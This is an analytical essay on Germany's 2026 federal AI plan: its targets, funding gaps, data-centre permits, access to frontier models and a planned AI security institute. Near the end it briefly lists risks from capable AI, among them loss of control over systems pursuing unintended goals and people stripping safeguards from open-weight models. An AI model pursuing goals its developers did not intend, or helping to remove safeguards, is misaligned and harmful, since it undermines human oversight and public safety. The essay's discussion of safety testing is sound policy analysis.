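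The OECD arranged its findings by the strategy's six priorities: people, research, transfer and application, the world of work, the regulatory framework, and society. It also covered AI infrastructure separately, which was not one of the six. The November report also has six divisions, which Grams IT lists as society, security, application, infrastructure, frontier AI and talent.

The two lists of headings give a quick idea of how German AI policy has shifted. The newer one adds infrastructure, security and frontier AI, and drops research, the world of work and the regulatory framework. The missing headings fit two of the criticisms quite well, that the ministries wrote little about European law and that they offered employees less than the Greens did. On those subjects the older strategy was broader, at least in its outline. Ministries can still cover a subject without giving it a chapter,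 though, and research presumably appears under frontier AI.

Responsibilities have also changed since 2024, when Germany had no Digital Ministry and no standing group of state secretaries for AI. The OECD's description of German AI governance is therefore out of date.

### AI inside the ministries

The ministries use AI as well as make policy on it. Their rules for chatbots differ a good deal, as the government's answer to the Left party in July showed, but their tools differ less. ITZBund, the federal government's IT service provider, developed the Kipitz platform for the whole federal administration, so a ministry that wants a chatbot does not have to buy its own. The federal register of AI systems, called Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), is meant to let agencies find and reuse each other's systems.

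A register of systems is little help in finding out how officials use them. In August 2026 the federal ministries said that they had so far used AI only as support when writing speeches, guest articles and other texts, according to the news report *Ministerien nutzen KI nach eigenen Angaben nur als Unterstützung* (2026). The ministries appear to share a position, but "support" can mean anything from correcting commas to producing a first draft that an official then edits, so two ministries could give the same answer and work in completely different ways. They were also describing their own conduct, and an incautious answer would have embarrassed them.

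In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/7443*, members of parliament ask, among other things, whether Digital Minister Wildberger published articles that AI had written wholly or in part, which company's model produced them, whether the editors knew, and what the ministry put on file. The questions also refer to the outcome of an earlier freedom of information request for the minister's chatbot logs. They prove nothing about Wildberger's articles, but they point to a gap in what the ministries disclose, because a public register of AI systems would not contain the answer to any of them.

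The Digital Ministry plans to use AI for more than help with drafting. In a speech of 20 March 2026 on implementing the EU's AI Act, printed in the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 30-1* (2026), the ministry presented itself as leading by example. It mentioned its work with Kipitz and its "Agentic AI Hub", a programme to bring AI agents into public administration. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps on its own. It might, for instance, check whether an application is complete, request the missing papers and prepare a decision for an official to sign. Menhard reports that Wildberger wants to invest above all in AI for the public sector.

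Both Kipitz and the hub were running before the task force existed, so the November target that 90 percent of federal agencies should use AI builds on existing work. But the target sets a goal for every ministry, including those that have shown little interest so far, and it will require someone to ask all the agencies what they use. The ministries' own use of AI only partly supports the Chancellery's complaint about scatter, because they share a platform and a register but lack common rules and a reliable picture of daily practice.

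### Old, extended and new

The more damaging charge is that the ministries relabelled what they already had. Tracing individual items in the November report back to earlier documents can test this. In the table below, an item is "old" if an earlier plan contained it in substance, "extended" if the task force changed its scope, number or backing, and "new" if it has no real counterpart in the earlier AI plans. The table includes targets as well as projects, so its counts cannot be converted into shares of the 18 key measures.

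| Item in the November report | Where it came from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of economic output from AI | Hightech Agenda, July 2025 | Old |
| Four times the AI data centre capacity | Wildberger's speech of May 2026 | Old |
| Gigafactories | EU plans of 2025; AI roadmap, May 2026 | Old |
| Plattform Industrie 4.0 | Industry associations founded it in 2013 | Old |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | Immigration laws of 2020 and 2023 | Old |
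| AI security institute | Government announcement, June 2026 | Extended |
| More AI start-ups | AI roadmap, May 2026 | Extended |
| More companies using AI | AI roadmap, May 2026 | Extended |
| Access to frontier models | AI roadmap, May 2026, in part | Extended |
| AI in 90 percent of federal agencies | Existing tools, but apparently no earlier target | New |
| Quarterly review by state secretaries | Occasional progress reports on the 2018 strategy | New |

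The older items are well known. Plattform Industrie 4.0 predates the national AI strategy by five years and has existed under three chancellors. The ministries may have specific new steps on immigration in mind, but governments of every composition have promised to make it easier for skilled workers to come to Germany.

An "extended" target is not always more ambitious. In the roadmap, the Hightech Agenda Deutschland aims to quadruple the number of AI start-ups by 2030, while the task force aims to triple it. That looks like a retreat within six months, but the two targets may count from different years. If the number of start-ups had already grown by a third since the roadmap's starting year, tripling today's number would give the same result as quadrupling the old one. A common plan ought to clear this up, because a ministry could otherwise use the same data to report success on one target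 and failure on the other.

The ministries have made the target for companies broader and, for any single company, much easier to meet. The roadmap's target is for about 50 percent of manufacturers to use AI in their core processes by 2030, according to an English summary by Plattform Lernende Systeme, an AI expert network that the research ministry founded in 2017. The task force's targets for large and for smaller companies cover the whole economy and count any use of AI. A machine builder that uses a chatbot only to write payment reminders would count towards the November target but not the roadmap's.

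The security institute is a similar case, except that the number of ministries backing it changed. The Zentrum accepts this as new, but wants the institute to be more than a name and a few posts at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grouped together on paper.

The approach to frontier models is the most likely to be a substantial addition. The research ministry (BMFTR) already had a milestone for a frontier model in its roadmap, alongside others for a gigafactory, data centres and test centres. The task force went further and combined access to foreign models, European alternatives and research in one approach, with the European models as a fallback. The Zentrum, which is critical of most of the rest, treats this as an explicit strategy and distinguishes it from the measures it already knew. However, it suspects that securing access means continuing with American suppliers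 and describing it more favourably, so it is not sure how much will change.

Some proposals are hard to classify as new or old. Grams IT mentions a target of at most two and a half years between the application for a data centre and the start of its operation. The economics ministry's commission had already called for simpler permits in April. A deadline is more useful than a general call for simplification, because everybody can see when an authority has missed it, but it is still a version of an existing idea.

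The Zentrum is largely right about the content. Most of the items that can be traced build on earlier ministry work, and in several cases that work is only months old. The two clearest additions, the target for federal agencies and the quarterly review, concern the government's own operations.

### Ten percent of the economy

The goal of generating 10 percent of economic output with AI changed little from one document to the next. Germany's gross domestic product was about 4.3 trillion euros in 2024, so the target amounts to about 430 billion euros a year, before any growth.

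The 10 percent goal first appeared in the Hightech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted in July 2025. The government then consulted experts and organisations on the roadmaps for its key technologies. In the questionnaire, of which the research network ErUM-Data-Hub keeps a copy, it listed the 10 percent first among the Agenda's AI goals and asked respondents what priority they gave it. In May 2026 the research ministry put the same sentence at the front of its brochure on the AI roadmap, alongside the aim of raising labour productivity. In November the goal became one of the task force's targets. The number stayed the same throughout, and the only visible difference is that Grams IT gives the November version with the words "at least".

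Merz's cabinet adopted the Hightech Agenda a year before the state secretaries met, so every minister had already agreed to the 10 percent goal. The task force therefore did not win the other ministries over to it.

The goal lacked a way to measure progress towards it. The research ministry openly described measuring the effects as a central part of the roadmap process that it still had to work out as it went along, and it offered the roadmap's indicators as starting points and first examples. Some milestones have no number. One is that Germany should have "substantially" increased the number of its AI products and applications by 2030, so the government could count almost any increase as meeting it.

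The task force could usefully have defined what counts as output generated with AI, named the ministry or statistical office that would measure it, and published the current level. Without the current level, nobody can tell whether 10 percent is ambitious or nearly reached already. The ministries will only have repeated the number unless the monitoring supplies these things, which would turn the slogan into a target and make it matter little that the slogan was old.

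### What agreement is worth

The government can reply to the charge of relabelling that the task force was never meant to produce original ideas. Its assignment, as Unternehmen-Heute reported in July, was to take stock and then align. On this view, the ministries needed to stop pursuing their existing ideas separately more than they needed new ones. A measure from the research ministry's roadmap is more likely to succeed once the economics and finance ministries have also endorsed it, because under the departmental principle the research minister cannot make them help.

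This view has independent support. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government, considers Germany weak in AI relative to other countries. EFI (2026) attributes this weakness less to research than to difficulty developing new ideas and putting them into use. In the German government, responsibility for these stages is split between ministries. The research ministry funds the laboratory, the economics ministry supports the company that might sell the result, and a third ministry is often responsible for the hospital or railway that might buy it. If promising work is lost as it passes between ministries, a plan that connects existing measures could achieve more than a new programme in any one ministry.

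The reply's weakness is that about 18 state secretaries can easily agree on a document that includes each ministry's own projects and requires nobody to give anything up. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they coordinated anything.

Better evidence would be that a ministry had given up a programme for the common plan. If the stocktake found two ministries funding much the same thing, one of them should have ended its programme or merged it into the other's. If the government published the stocktake, outsiders could easily check this by comparing the list from the summer of 2026 with the programmes still running a year later. Unless it does, the public has to take the coordination on trust.

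The task force could also fairly claim some credit if the AI projects in Bitkom's count of digital policy projects start to finish faster than the others. A rise in the number of completed projects would be less convincing, because governments always finish more of their programme as the term goes on.

Applicants for support would probably be the first to notice any improvement. The economics ministry's commission wrote that new funds or measures are not enough, and that the government must always consider how easily recipients can use them. At the moment, a medium-sized manufacturer that wants to develop an AI system for its own machines may have to find out whether its project counts as research, business support or digital infrastructure before it knows which ministry to approach. None of the six earlier plans gave such companies a single place to apply, so it would be an advance if the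 ministries did so by 2027.

How long the agreement lasts also matters. After 2018 the three ministries in charge of the AI strategy reported on it after a year, revised it after two and then took it no further. The new arrangement is tighter, with meetings at least every three months, and Menzel calls the result a work assignment more than a report. But the old arrangement also began well, and it lapsed around the time a new government arrived with its own priorities.

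## Whether the targets can be met without new money or binding force

According to Grams IT, the ministries state on page 10 of the November report that the agreed targets, indicators and measures are not funding decisions and do not pre-empt the budget. They also do not bind the Länder or the municipalities, although the ministries expect every level of government to help reach the targets.

Some of these limits are set by law. Only parliament can grant federal money, and a report by federal ministries cannot oblige a state government or a town council to do anything. The clause on funding is also routine, since the coalition partners put their whole 2025 coalition agreement under a similar reservation. But the ministries could have named the sum they would ask parliament for, as the government did in 2018 when it attached 3 billion euros to the first AI strategy.

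The blog's headline puts the price of the 18 measures at zero euros. The document does allocate no money to them, but the headline understates the funding behind them, because many are older projects with their own budgets. If the plan contains little that is new, as critics complain, the complaint that it has no money is therefore weaker. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie limits its complaint about money to the new projects and leaves open that funding may follow.

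How much the missing money matters also depends on the target, because companies, investors and ordinary users would do much of the work themselves.

### What the ministries will count

Grams IT counted 46 indicators in the report's tables and complains that some have no target value. Without a target, the ministries can report a figure every year but cannot fall short. It is reasonable to collect a year or two of data before setting a target for something nobody has measured before, but waiting longer is not defensible.

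A target value does not help much either if the ministries count the wrong thing. For example, a minister could truthfully quote any of three figures for Germany's fibre-optic network. By mid-2025 fibre ran close to about 24.6 million homes, according to the European Commission's *Digital Decade 2026 country report* (2026), part of a yearly review of each EU country's progress towards the EU's 2030 digital goals. Only about 10 million of those homes could subscribe to a fibre service, and roughly 6 million did.

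The AI targets have the same problem, since a federal agency counts towards the 90 percent goal whether ten of its employees use an AI application or ten thousand. The government can also reach that goal more easily than the others without outside help, because each minister has authority over the agencies in their own portfolio and the administration already has the Kipitz platform.

The government also wants at least 80 percent of the population to use AI in everyday life by 2030, Grams IT reports. This should cost the state very little, because people can already use chatbots for free and phone makers build AI into their products. It is less clear that people will use AI well. In 2025 only 59.6 percent of people in Germany had at least basic digital skills, according to the European Commission. Germany has a separate goal of raising that share to 80 percent by 2030. If AI use grows faster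 than these skills, the government could meet its AI target partly through people who cannot judge the answers they get.

### Companies are nearly on course already

The European Commission reports that 26.0 percent of German companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 19.8 percent a year earlier. The EU average was 20.0 percent. The German government wants 55 percent of small and medium-sized companies to use AI by 2030. Nearly all the companies counted are small or medium-sized, so the overall rate is a good approximation for this group.

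The share of companies using AI has to rise by 5.8 percentage points a year to go from 26 to 55 percent in five years. It rose by 6.2 points in the last year. If it keeps rising by that amount, it will reach 57 percent in 2030, and the government will have met its target without further action. In relative terms, the number of companies using AI has to grow by about 16 percent a year, roughly half the latest rate.

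The Federal Statistical Office found that 48 percent of companies with 250 or more employees used AI in 2024. That share would have to rise by a little over five percentage points a year to reach 80 percent by 2030. The last fifth of companies are usually slow to adopt a technology, but the 80 percent target doesn't depend on them, and large companies can pay for their own software.

Bitkom's September 2026 survey found 57 percent of companies using AI, which makes the target look even easier to meet. The two results do not contradict each other, because Bitkom's survey is more recent and asks different companies different questions. But if the ministries used Bitkom's figure as their baseline, smaller firms might already be at or near the 2030 target. The ministries need to choose now which statistic they will use, before anyone knows which will show better results.

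A target this close to the trend is a poor test of the plan, because the government could meet it even if every measure failed. Public money could still change how companies use AI. The European Commission finds that German companies use digital technology mostly to become more productive and less often to develop new products or business models. It also lists obstacles that a small firm cannot easily remove alone, including too few staff, too little money, weak data processing and complicated rules.

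The federal programme Mittelstand-Digital and the European Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres where companies can get advice and test technology, already help smaller firms with these. Germany also hosts two of the EU's 19 AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers and expertise. In its roadmap, the research ministry promises to expand advice, trial sites and transfer programmes for smaller firms, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme. Such an expansion normally costs money. Without the expansion, many companies will probably have a chatbot subscription, but few will have changed how they work.

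### Data centres need permits more than grants

The target for AI data centres is much more demanding. Capacity has to grow by about 32 percent a year to quadruple between 2025 and 2030. If it did not grow in 2026, it would have to grow by 41 percent a year over the remaining four years. Germany already has more data centres than any other EU country, so it is not starting from the kind of small base that makes high growth rates easier to reach.

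The table below shows what steady progress would look like if the figure for data centres grew by the same percentage every year and the figure for smaller firms rose by the same number of points every year.

| End of year | AI data centre capacity (2025 = 100) | Smaller firms using AI (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 26 |
| 2026 | 132 | 32 |
| 2027 | 174 | 38 |
| 2028 | 230 | 43 |
| 2029 | 303 | 49 |
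| 2030 | 400 | 55 |

More than half of the new data centre capacity would arrive in the last two years. At the end of 2027 the country would have only a quarter of the planned increase and still be on schedule. State secretaries who look only at the distance to the final target could therefore become alarmed too early or, more likely, assume for too long that the growth will come later. Actual construction will be less even, because one very large site can noticeably raise the national total.

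The ministries' target is at most two and a half years from application to operation. A centre that takes the full time must apply by the middle of 2028 to be in operation by the end of 2030. The target implies that procedures now take longer. If they do, the deadline for applying is earlier, and for some projects it may be only months away.

Private companies pay for most data centres, so a lack of federal grants need not stop construction. Data centres do need building permits, environmental approvals and a grid connection. Municipal, district and Länder authorities issue most of the permits, and grid operators provide the connections. The federal ministries have set a deadline for these offices, but their report does not oblige the offices to meet it.

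The Bundestag can write binding deadlines into federal building and environmental law, often with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder governments. That takes negotiation but little money. It would make the target of two and a half years legally binding, but it would not give understaffed building offices more engineers.

Fibre is again a warning, because it also relies heavily on private investment and local approval. Germany planned to reach 50 percent of homes by 2025 but reached 44 percent. The European Commission attributes the shortfall partly to slow approvals, conflicts of interest between property owners and telecoms companies, and poor records of what had already been built.

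Money matters more directly for electricity. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz's *Abschlussbericht* combines lower energy costs, fewer regulatory hurdles and simpler approvals in a single recommendation. The last two mostly involve law and administration. But if the state lowers operators' power prices, taxpayers or other customers have to make up the difference. Some of the commission's other ideas, such as using the defence budget to encourage innovation, would only redirect existing money.

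### What binding the Länder would achieve

A law that commits everyone might not be enough to meet the plan's targets. The Online Access Act of 2017, which Grams IT also mentions, obliged the federal government and the Länder, including their municipalities, to offer their services online by the end of 2022, but they missed the deadline by a wide margin.

Three years later the problem persisted. Germany's score for digital public services for citizens fell slightly, from 78.9 to 78.1 on the EU's scale of 0 to 100, while the EU average was 84.6. The European Commission blames technical, organisational and political difficulties, made worse because responsibility is split between levels of government. The Act set goals for thousands of authorities but provided no common software and no penalties for failure.

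The federal government often has more influence when it pays. The Länder are responsible for schools, for example, but the federal government has influenced how schools use technology by sharing the cost through the Digital Pact, now in its second version. Money and binding force can partly replace each other. A plan with neither has to rely on the goodwill of the Länder, which matters most for permits, schools and universities, where the federal ministries can do least alone.

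### The 73-fold gap

The ministries' lack of money looks worst beside the figures they provide on private investment. Private investors put about 286 billion dollars into AI in the United States in 2025 and 3.9 billion in Germany. Grams IT calculates that the American sum is about 73 times as large and calls this a different league.

Part of the gap reflects the size of the American economy, which is about six times as large as Germany's. Relative to the economy, the gap is still roughly twelvefold, and per person it is about eighteenfold. To match the American rate, investors would have to put about 47 billion dollars a year into AI in Germany, more than any plausible federal programme could supply.

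The comparison also leaves out what established companies spend on AI themselves, because it counts only what investors put into AI companies. If Bosch pays its own engineers to develop a system for its factories, that spending isn't counted, and much of German industry works like this. Google's and Microsoft's spending on their own data centres isn't counted either, so a full count might well make the gap wider. Public money is missing on both sides. In Germany, the 5 billion euros the government promised for its old AI strategy up to 2025 came to perhaps 700 million a year.

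China relies more on the state. Grams IT cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing plans to spend about 295 billion dollars of public money over five years on a national network of AI data centres, or about 59 billion a year for computing infrastructure alone. Comparing this directly with Germany's 3.9 billion would be misleading, because the German figure is actual private investment, but the Chinese plan does suggest that Germany cannot compete on how much it builds.

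The blog concedes that the ministries have a good answer to this: concentrate on specialised industrial models, robotics and industrial data, where a country might lead with less money. EFI's *Jahresgutachten 2026* (2026) gives another answer, recommending that the national AI strategy have a European orientation and avoid technological dependence. A group of countries can afford computing centres and models that Germany could not pay for alone, but its members have to agree on where to put the centres.

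The investment gap has little bearing on whether a furniture maker in Westphalia starts using AI, since it can buy a subscription like any other company. The gap matters for the targets that require Germany to produce AI: tripling the number of start-ups and taking part in at least three European laboratories for frontier models. New companies need investors and computing power, and laboratories need far more of both. The critics' complaint about money is most convincing for these targets. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie expects the amount of funding to show whether the government intends to pursue European models or will use them to disguise continued dependence.

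### Who can demand a correction

If the state secretaries keep to the quarterly schedule that Hesse reports, their first review of the plan is due by early February 2027. They would hold about nine such meetings before the next regular federal election in early 2029.

Regular meetings can help. A state secretary who has to explain a delay to colleagues every three months has a reason to avoid one, and the Digital Ministry can put the bad figures at the top of the agenda. But the state secretaries will judge measures that they and their ministers are responsible for. If the economics ministry falls behind, the Digital Ministry can keep asking it to do more, but only the chancellor or the cabinet can apply real pressure, and they need to apply it on many other issues too.

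Germany's experience with the EU's digital targets shows that governments do respond to outside monitoring without sanctions, but usually with small changes. The government set itself eight interim targets for 2025, and the European Commission considers half of them on track. One was too low to be useful: Germany aimed for 24 percent of companies to use AI, cloud services or data analytics, and the actual share was 63.2 percent. The Commission also made seven recommendations in 2025. Germany made significant policy changes in response to one and some changes in response to five, and did not act on the remaining one.

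The departmental principle allows a stricter procedure, as the Climate Protection Act of 2019 showed. The act set a yearly emissions limit for each sector of the economy, such as transport or buildings, and gave the responsible ministry three months to present an emergency programme if its sector exceeded the limit. But the procedure was politically weak. In 2022 an independent expert council found the transport ministry's programme inadequate, and in 2024 the governing coalition replaced the duty on single ministries with a looser duty on the government as a whole.

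An AI version of the original rule might require a ministry to publish a new plan within three months if its indicator falls below an agreed path. The rule would need such a path for every target, an outside body to check the figures, and someone willing to criticise a minister publicly. A target for 2030 alone does not provide a path.

Members of the Bundestag can also question the government about every indicator, and the government has to answer. The budget committee can go further and freeze part of a ministry's funds until the ministry explains itself. This only works if parliament has granted money for the measure, so a measure without a budget is also harder for parliament to control.

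### Whether the report can still steer the budget

The best defence of the ministries is that agreement has to come before money. A research minister who asks for more funds usually competes with every other minister, but can now use the November report to point to a goal that the finance ministry has also accepted. On this view, the finance ministry would not have signed without the clause on page 10, and the money can follow once the ministries know what they want to buy.

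This is plausible, but a report published on 2 November comes too late for more than small changes to the 2027 budget. In a normal year the cabinet adopts the draft federal budget in the summer, and the Bundestag passes it in late November. The first budget the report could influence from the start is the one for 2028, which makes money available in January 2028. By then, 14 months of the period the government calls decisive, which it puts at 12 to 18 months, will have passed.

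Ministries can move faster by shifting money they already have. This would be a good time to do it, because many digital programmes are ending. The European Commission reports that two thirds of the measures in Germany's national plan for the EU's digital targets expire by the end of 2026. These measures account for 15.33 billion euros, a third of the plan's public funding. The remaining 31 billion or so belongs to measures that continue. These sums cover all digital policy, from broadband to online services, not only AI.

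However, the EU's pandemic recovery fund makes its last payments in 2026. Germany assigned 12.8 billion euros of its plan under that fund to digital projects. Ministries that want to continue these projects will have to pay for them from domestic budgets, where the projects will compete with the new AI measures.

Budget talks usually begin in earnest early in the preceding year, so talks on the 2028 budget should start in early 2027, around when the state secretaries are due to hold their first quarterly meeting. They could use that meeting to estimate the cost of each of the 18 key measures and decide which to fund first. The agreement will have changed how the government spends its money if the finance ministry's state secretary then supports another ministry's request because it serves a common target, but not if every ministry submits its own list of requests as before.

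## Whether the plan secures access to leading models and deals with their risks

Even a well-funded plan would leave German companies exposed as long as the best AI models belong to foreign firms. In mid-June 2026, for example, a US export order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's frontier models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut both down completely at short notice, according to Bitkom's July position paper *Make AGI preparedness a national priority*. The Greens open their July motion with this order, which came about two weeks before the task force first met.

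The ministries agreed on an approach to frontier models with four parts, as the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie sets out:

1. "Sovereign" access to the most capable models in the world
2. Models from European companies, developed together with partner countries that share Germany's values, as a fallback
3. Highly specialised models for industry, in fields where German companies have data and know-how that others lack
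4. Research into new kinds of AI and chips, which might let Germany leapfrog the current leaders

A company that needs the best available model next year will almost certainly have to get it from the United States. The fallback, the industrial models and the research will take longer, so continued access to American models is necessary in the meantime.

### Access to American models

A contract can't guarantee this access, because an American supplier has to obey American law whatever it has promised its customers. Running the models in Germany helps a little, because German authorities can then keep their data in the country. In September 2025 the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced such a service for the public sector, "OpenAI for Germany", hosted by an SAP subsidiary on Microsoft technology. But whether the June order applied depended on who was using the models, so a server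 in Germany would probably not have been exempt.

An agreement between the German and American governments would be worth more. Washington could promise to exempt close allies from export controls on AI models, or at least to give them several months' notice. A later administration could break the promise, but companies would have some time to switch. Germany does not appear to have such an agreement. Buying from several American suppliers protects customers if one fails or raises its prices, but not if an export order covers them all.

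The Zentrum sees "sovereign access" as a new label for dependence on American suppliers. Whether it is right depends on what "sovereign" means. A better definition than the government's comes from a study for the Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a research centre on public-sector IT, in which Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025) assessed language model projects in the federal administration against three aims: being able to switch, being able to shape the technology, and having influence on suppliers.

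American models do badly on the second aim, since customers can adjust them only as far as the supplier allows. Switching models is more promising. A ministry whose software lets it replace the model within a week is much less dependent than one that would need a year, even if both use the same American model today. The government could require such software in its contracts at fairly low cost.

Germany also has more influence than the debate suggests. The Dutch company ASML builds the only machines that can make the most advanced chips, and these machines contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Withholding these parts would badly hurt Zeiss and Trumpf, so a German threat to do so would not be very credible. But American AI companies depend on German industry, and German negotiators can remind Washington of that.

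The Zentrum is therefore right about access taken alone. The government answers that access comes with three other parts and is meant to bridge the time until European models are good enough. In a May speech published by the Bundesregierung, Wildberger said Germany should build AI as well as use it, and needs its own rules, infrastructure and ecosystem to do so. This is a good answer if the government pays for the European part of the approach, but it has not yet said how much it will pay.

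According to research by the lobbying watchdog LobbyControl, which Menhard also mentions, Wildberger has personal connections to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. These connections help explain why critics are suspicious, but they are not evidence that OpenAI influenced the plan.

### A fallback from Europe and Canada

Training one large base model costs between 30 million and several hundred million euros, according to ATHENE, a German research centre for cybersecurity. A developer has to pay this again for each new generation, on top of salaries, failed experiments and the computers that serve customers. Bitkom puts the planned funding for AI under the Hightech Agenda at a few hundred million euros a year, excluding the gigafactories. If the government spent all of it on training, it could afford perhaps one model a year near the top of ATHENE's range.

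The economics ministry's commission on competition and AI has suggested another source of funding. In the short version of its recommendations, hosted by T-Systems, the commission says defence spending in the federal budget will rise to 152 billion euros by 2029 and calls for at least 10 percent of it to go into AI and other disruptive technologies. That would be about 15 billion euros a year. Bitkom calculates that the federal government currently plans to invest just over 1 billion euros in AI outside the military. But the armed forces will probably want drones and reconnaissance software before a general-purpose language model, so only a fraction of the 15 billion would help with the fallback.

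Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer of large language models, and German research institutes have already trained smaller ones that cover all the official EU languages. These European models are useful for many tasks, but a company that lost access to the best American models would notice that they are less capable.

Grams IT reports that the ministries want Germany to take part in at least three European frontier labs by 2030. The German word for "take part", *beteiligt*, can mean owning shares or just being involved. If a research partnership counts, Germany could meet the target within months. If the state or German companies have to own a substantial part of three labs that can compete with American labs, it is probably the most expensive target in the plan.

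It is also unclear whether three is the right number of laboratories. Computing power and top researchers are scarce in Europe, and one laboratory that gets most of them would be a better fallback than three that are each too small. The argument for several is that a single laboratory can fail or be bought.

That has already happened to Aleph Alpha, the German company that once seemed most likely to become a frontier lab. Founded in Heidelberg in 2019, it set out to build its own large language models. In 2024 it largely gave up competing with the American developers and concentrated on helping companies and public authorities use AI. Cohere has now bought it. Menhard considers the purchase the main result so far of Germany's alliance with Canada.

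If Aleph Alpha was meant to be a step towards a German frontier model, this was a loss, because a Canadian company now decides what to develop. Cohere is also not European, so it should not count towards the three laboratories. But the fallback explicitly includes partner countries, and companies can run Cohere's models on their own computers, where neither the American government nor Cohere could switch them off remotely. Cohere does train its models on American chips, as nearly all Western developers do, and an American company could still buy Cohere, and Aleph Alpha with it, if the governments concerned allowed the sale.

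### Industrial models and new designs

The case for specialised industrial models is easier to make. Bergt (2026), in *Digitalgipfel*, reports that experts advise Germany against entering an AI race and that the country could do well in particular fields. A model that predicts when a milling machine will break can be much smaller and cheaper than a frontier model because it doesn't need general abilities. It requires records of how thousands of such machines behaved before they broke, which German manufacturers have and OpenAI and Google mostly lack.

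It is difficult to get companies to share production data, since competitors can learn a lot from it. *Wettbewerbsfähige KI-Modelle für die deutsche Wirtschaft*, a paper from Fraunhofer, Germany's largest organisation for applied research, proposes "AI and data factories" that would bring together models, knowledge, computing power, capital and data. Fraunhofer wants Germany to lead the world in industrial AI by 2030 and considers close coordination between industry, research and politics critical. The task force could help with this coordination even without new money.

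Germany has some of the computing power for this. The supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich has been running since 2025, and Deutsche Telekom and the American chipmaker Nvidia have planned a computing centre for industry in Munich. Both facilities rely on Nvidia's chips.

Specialised models may not reduce dependence as much as the ministries hope, though. Developers often make them by training a general model further on industrial data, and if the general model is American, the specialised one still depends on American technology. General models could also become so good that they can do the specialised job after seeing only a few examples. German companies would then still have their data, but they would be supplying it to someone else's model.

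Developing new kinds of AI and chips is a long shot, but a reasonable one for a country with strong universities. Groups in Heidelberg and Dresden have worked for years on chips modelled on the brain, which could use far less power for some tasks, and the federal innovation agency SPRIND has funded work on new computing concepts. Moving from a working prototype to mass production takes years and a very expensive factory. In 2025, Intel gave up its plan for a large chip factory in Magdeburg. Even a breakthrough would not necessarily favour Germany. If researchers in Tübingen publish a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, American laboratories can use it the same week on a larger number of computers.

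### Would open models give Germany control?

Jutta Horstmann's claim that only open-source AI gives users full control has much merit. Once an authority has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, neither the developer nor a foreign government can take them back. The authority can run the model on its own computers, adapt it and keep it for as long as it likes, so its work would continue if the events of June 2026 were repeated.

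The word "only" goes too far, because a company also has some control over a closed model that it runs on its own premises, such as one of Cohere's. "Full" is doubtful even for open models. Developers often publish the weights without the training data, so users can't rebuild the model or easily check it for hidden flaws. Users also can't make the developer publish the next version. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and German ministries can hardly rely on those companies for long-term supply.

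Merz's point about competitiveness is also the government's answer to Horstmann. Horstmann told Menhard that the most capable models used in Germany come from the United States, and attributed this to the enormous sums invested there and to deregulation under President Trump. Merz's point is weaker for public bodies. A tax office has no competitors and can manage with a slightly weaker model, but it can't stop working for a month. The government could accept Horstmann's argument when it comes to public services and reject it for industry, which would be clearer than calling both "sovereign".

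Open weights also pose safety risks. If a published model turns out to help people write malware, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards the developer built in. A country that relies on open models needs to be able to test them well.

### The AI security institute

The ministries' most concrete commitment on risk is to build up the AI security institute. Hesse also reports a general aim of human control. The published summaries of the November report do not mention how dangerous a model would have to be for the government to restrict it, or who would decide.

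Such an institute would have many risks to work on. Bitkom's list of the risks from very capable AI includes cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, mass manipulation, and loss of control over systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Bitkom also notes that in April 2026 Anthropic presented a model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used operating systems and browsers. Such models can help defenders fix their software and help attackers break into it.

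Five months after the National Security Council decided in June to found the institute, the government does not appear to have published a budget or staff numbers for it, or explained what powers it will have. The institute could still turn out to be, as the Zentrum fears, a few regrouped posts at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

Placing the institute at or near the BSI could let it start sooner, because the BSI already has experts, secure facilities and contacts with foreign agencies. But the BSI's field is IT security, and experts in that field may not know whether a chatbot's advice on growing a virus is dangerous. Public-sector pay is another problem, because people who can test frontier models can earn several times as much at the companies that build them.

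Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), published in June, is the most detailed public proposal. Bitkom wants at least 100 million euros for the first two years and at least 75 million a year after that, similar to the British AI Security Institute's funding. The money would be released only if the institute hires top people. This condition is sensible because it would prevent what the Zentrum fears, an institute that exists only on paper. The institute's core task would be to test current and upcoming frontier models under controlled conditions and give the government reproducible results to base decisions on. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, and Bitkom reports an estimate that at least 150 other people in the British government work only on AI policy.

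Staff and money are of little use without access to the models. A tester who can use only the public version of a model learns how well the safeguards work, but may not find out what the model can do without them. The British institute gets deeper access, often before a model is released, mainly through voluntary agreements with the developers. German testers would need similar agreements. As foreign nationals, they would also need the US government's consent if it imposed another order like the one in June. The German government therefore has to deal with access and safety together. If it negotiates an exemption for German companies, it should also request one for its testers.

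### What European law already requires

European law offers another way to gain access to models. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. If it appointed experts from the German institute, they would have a legal right to access that Britain's institute lacks.

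Germany itself has no such powers over the models. National authorities mainly supervise AI systems, meaning products built with the models, such as software that sorts job applications. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires that people can understand the results, overrule them and stop the system. The ministries' promise of human control is therefore partly an existing legal duty. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

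Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for EU countries to name their supervisors. The Bundestag's budget committee reported on the government's bill on 10 June 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, 2026), and the Bundestag scheduled its debate and vote for the next day (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

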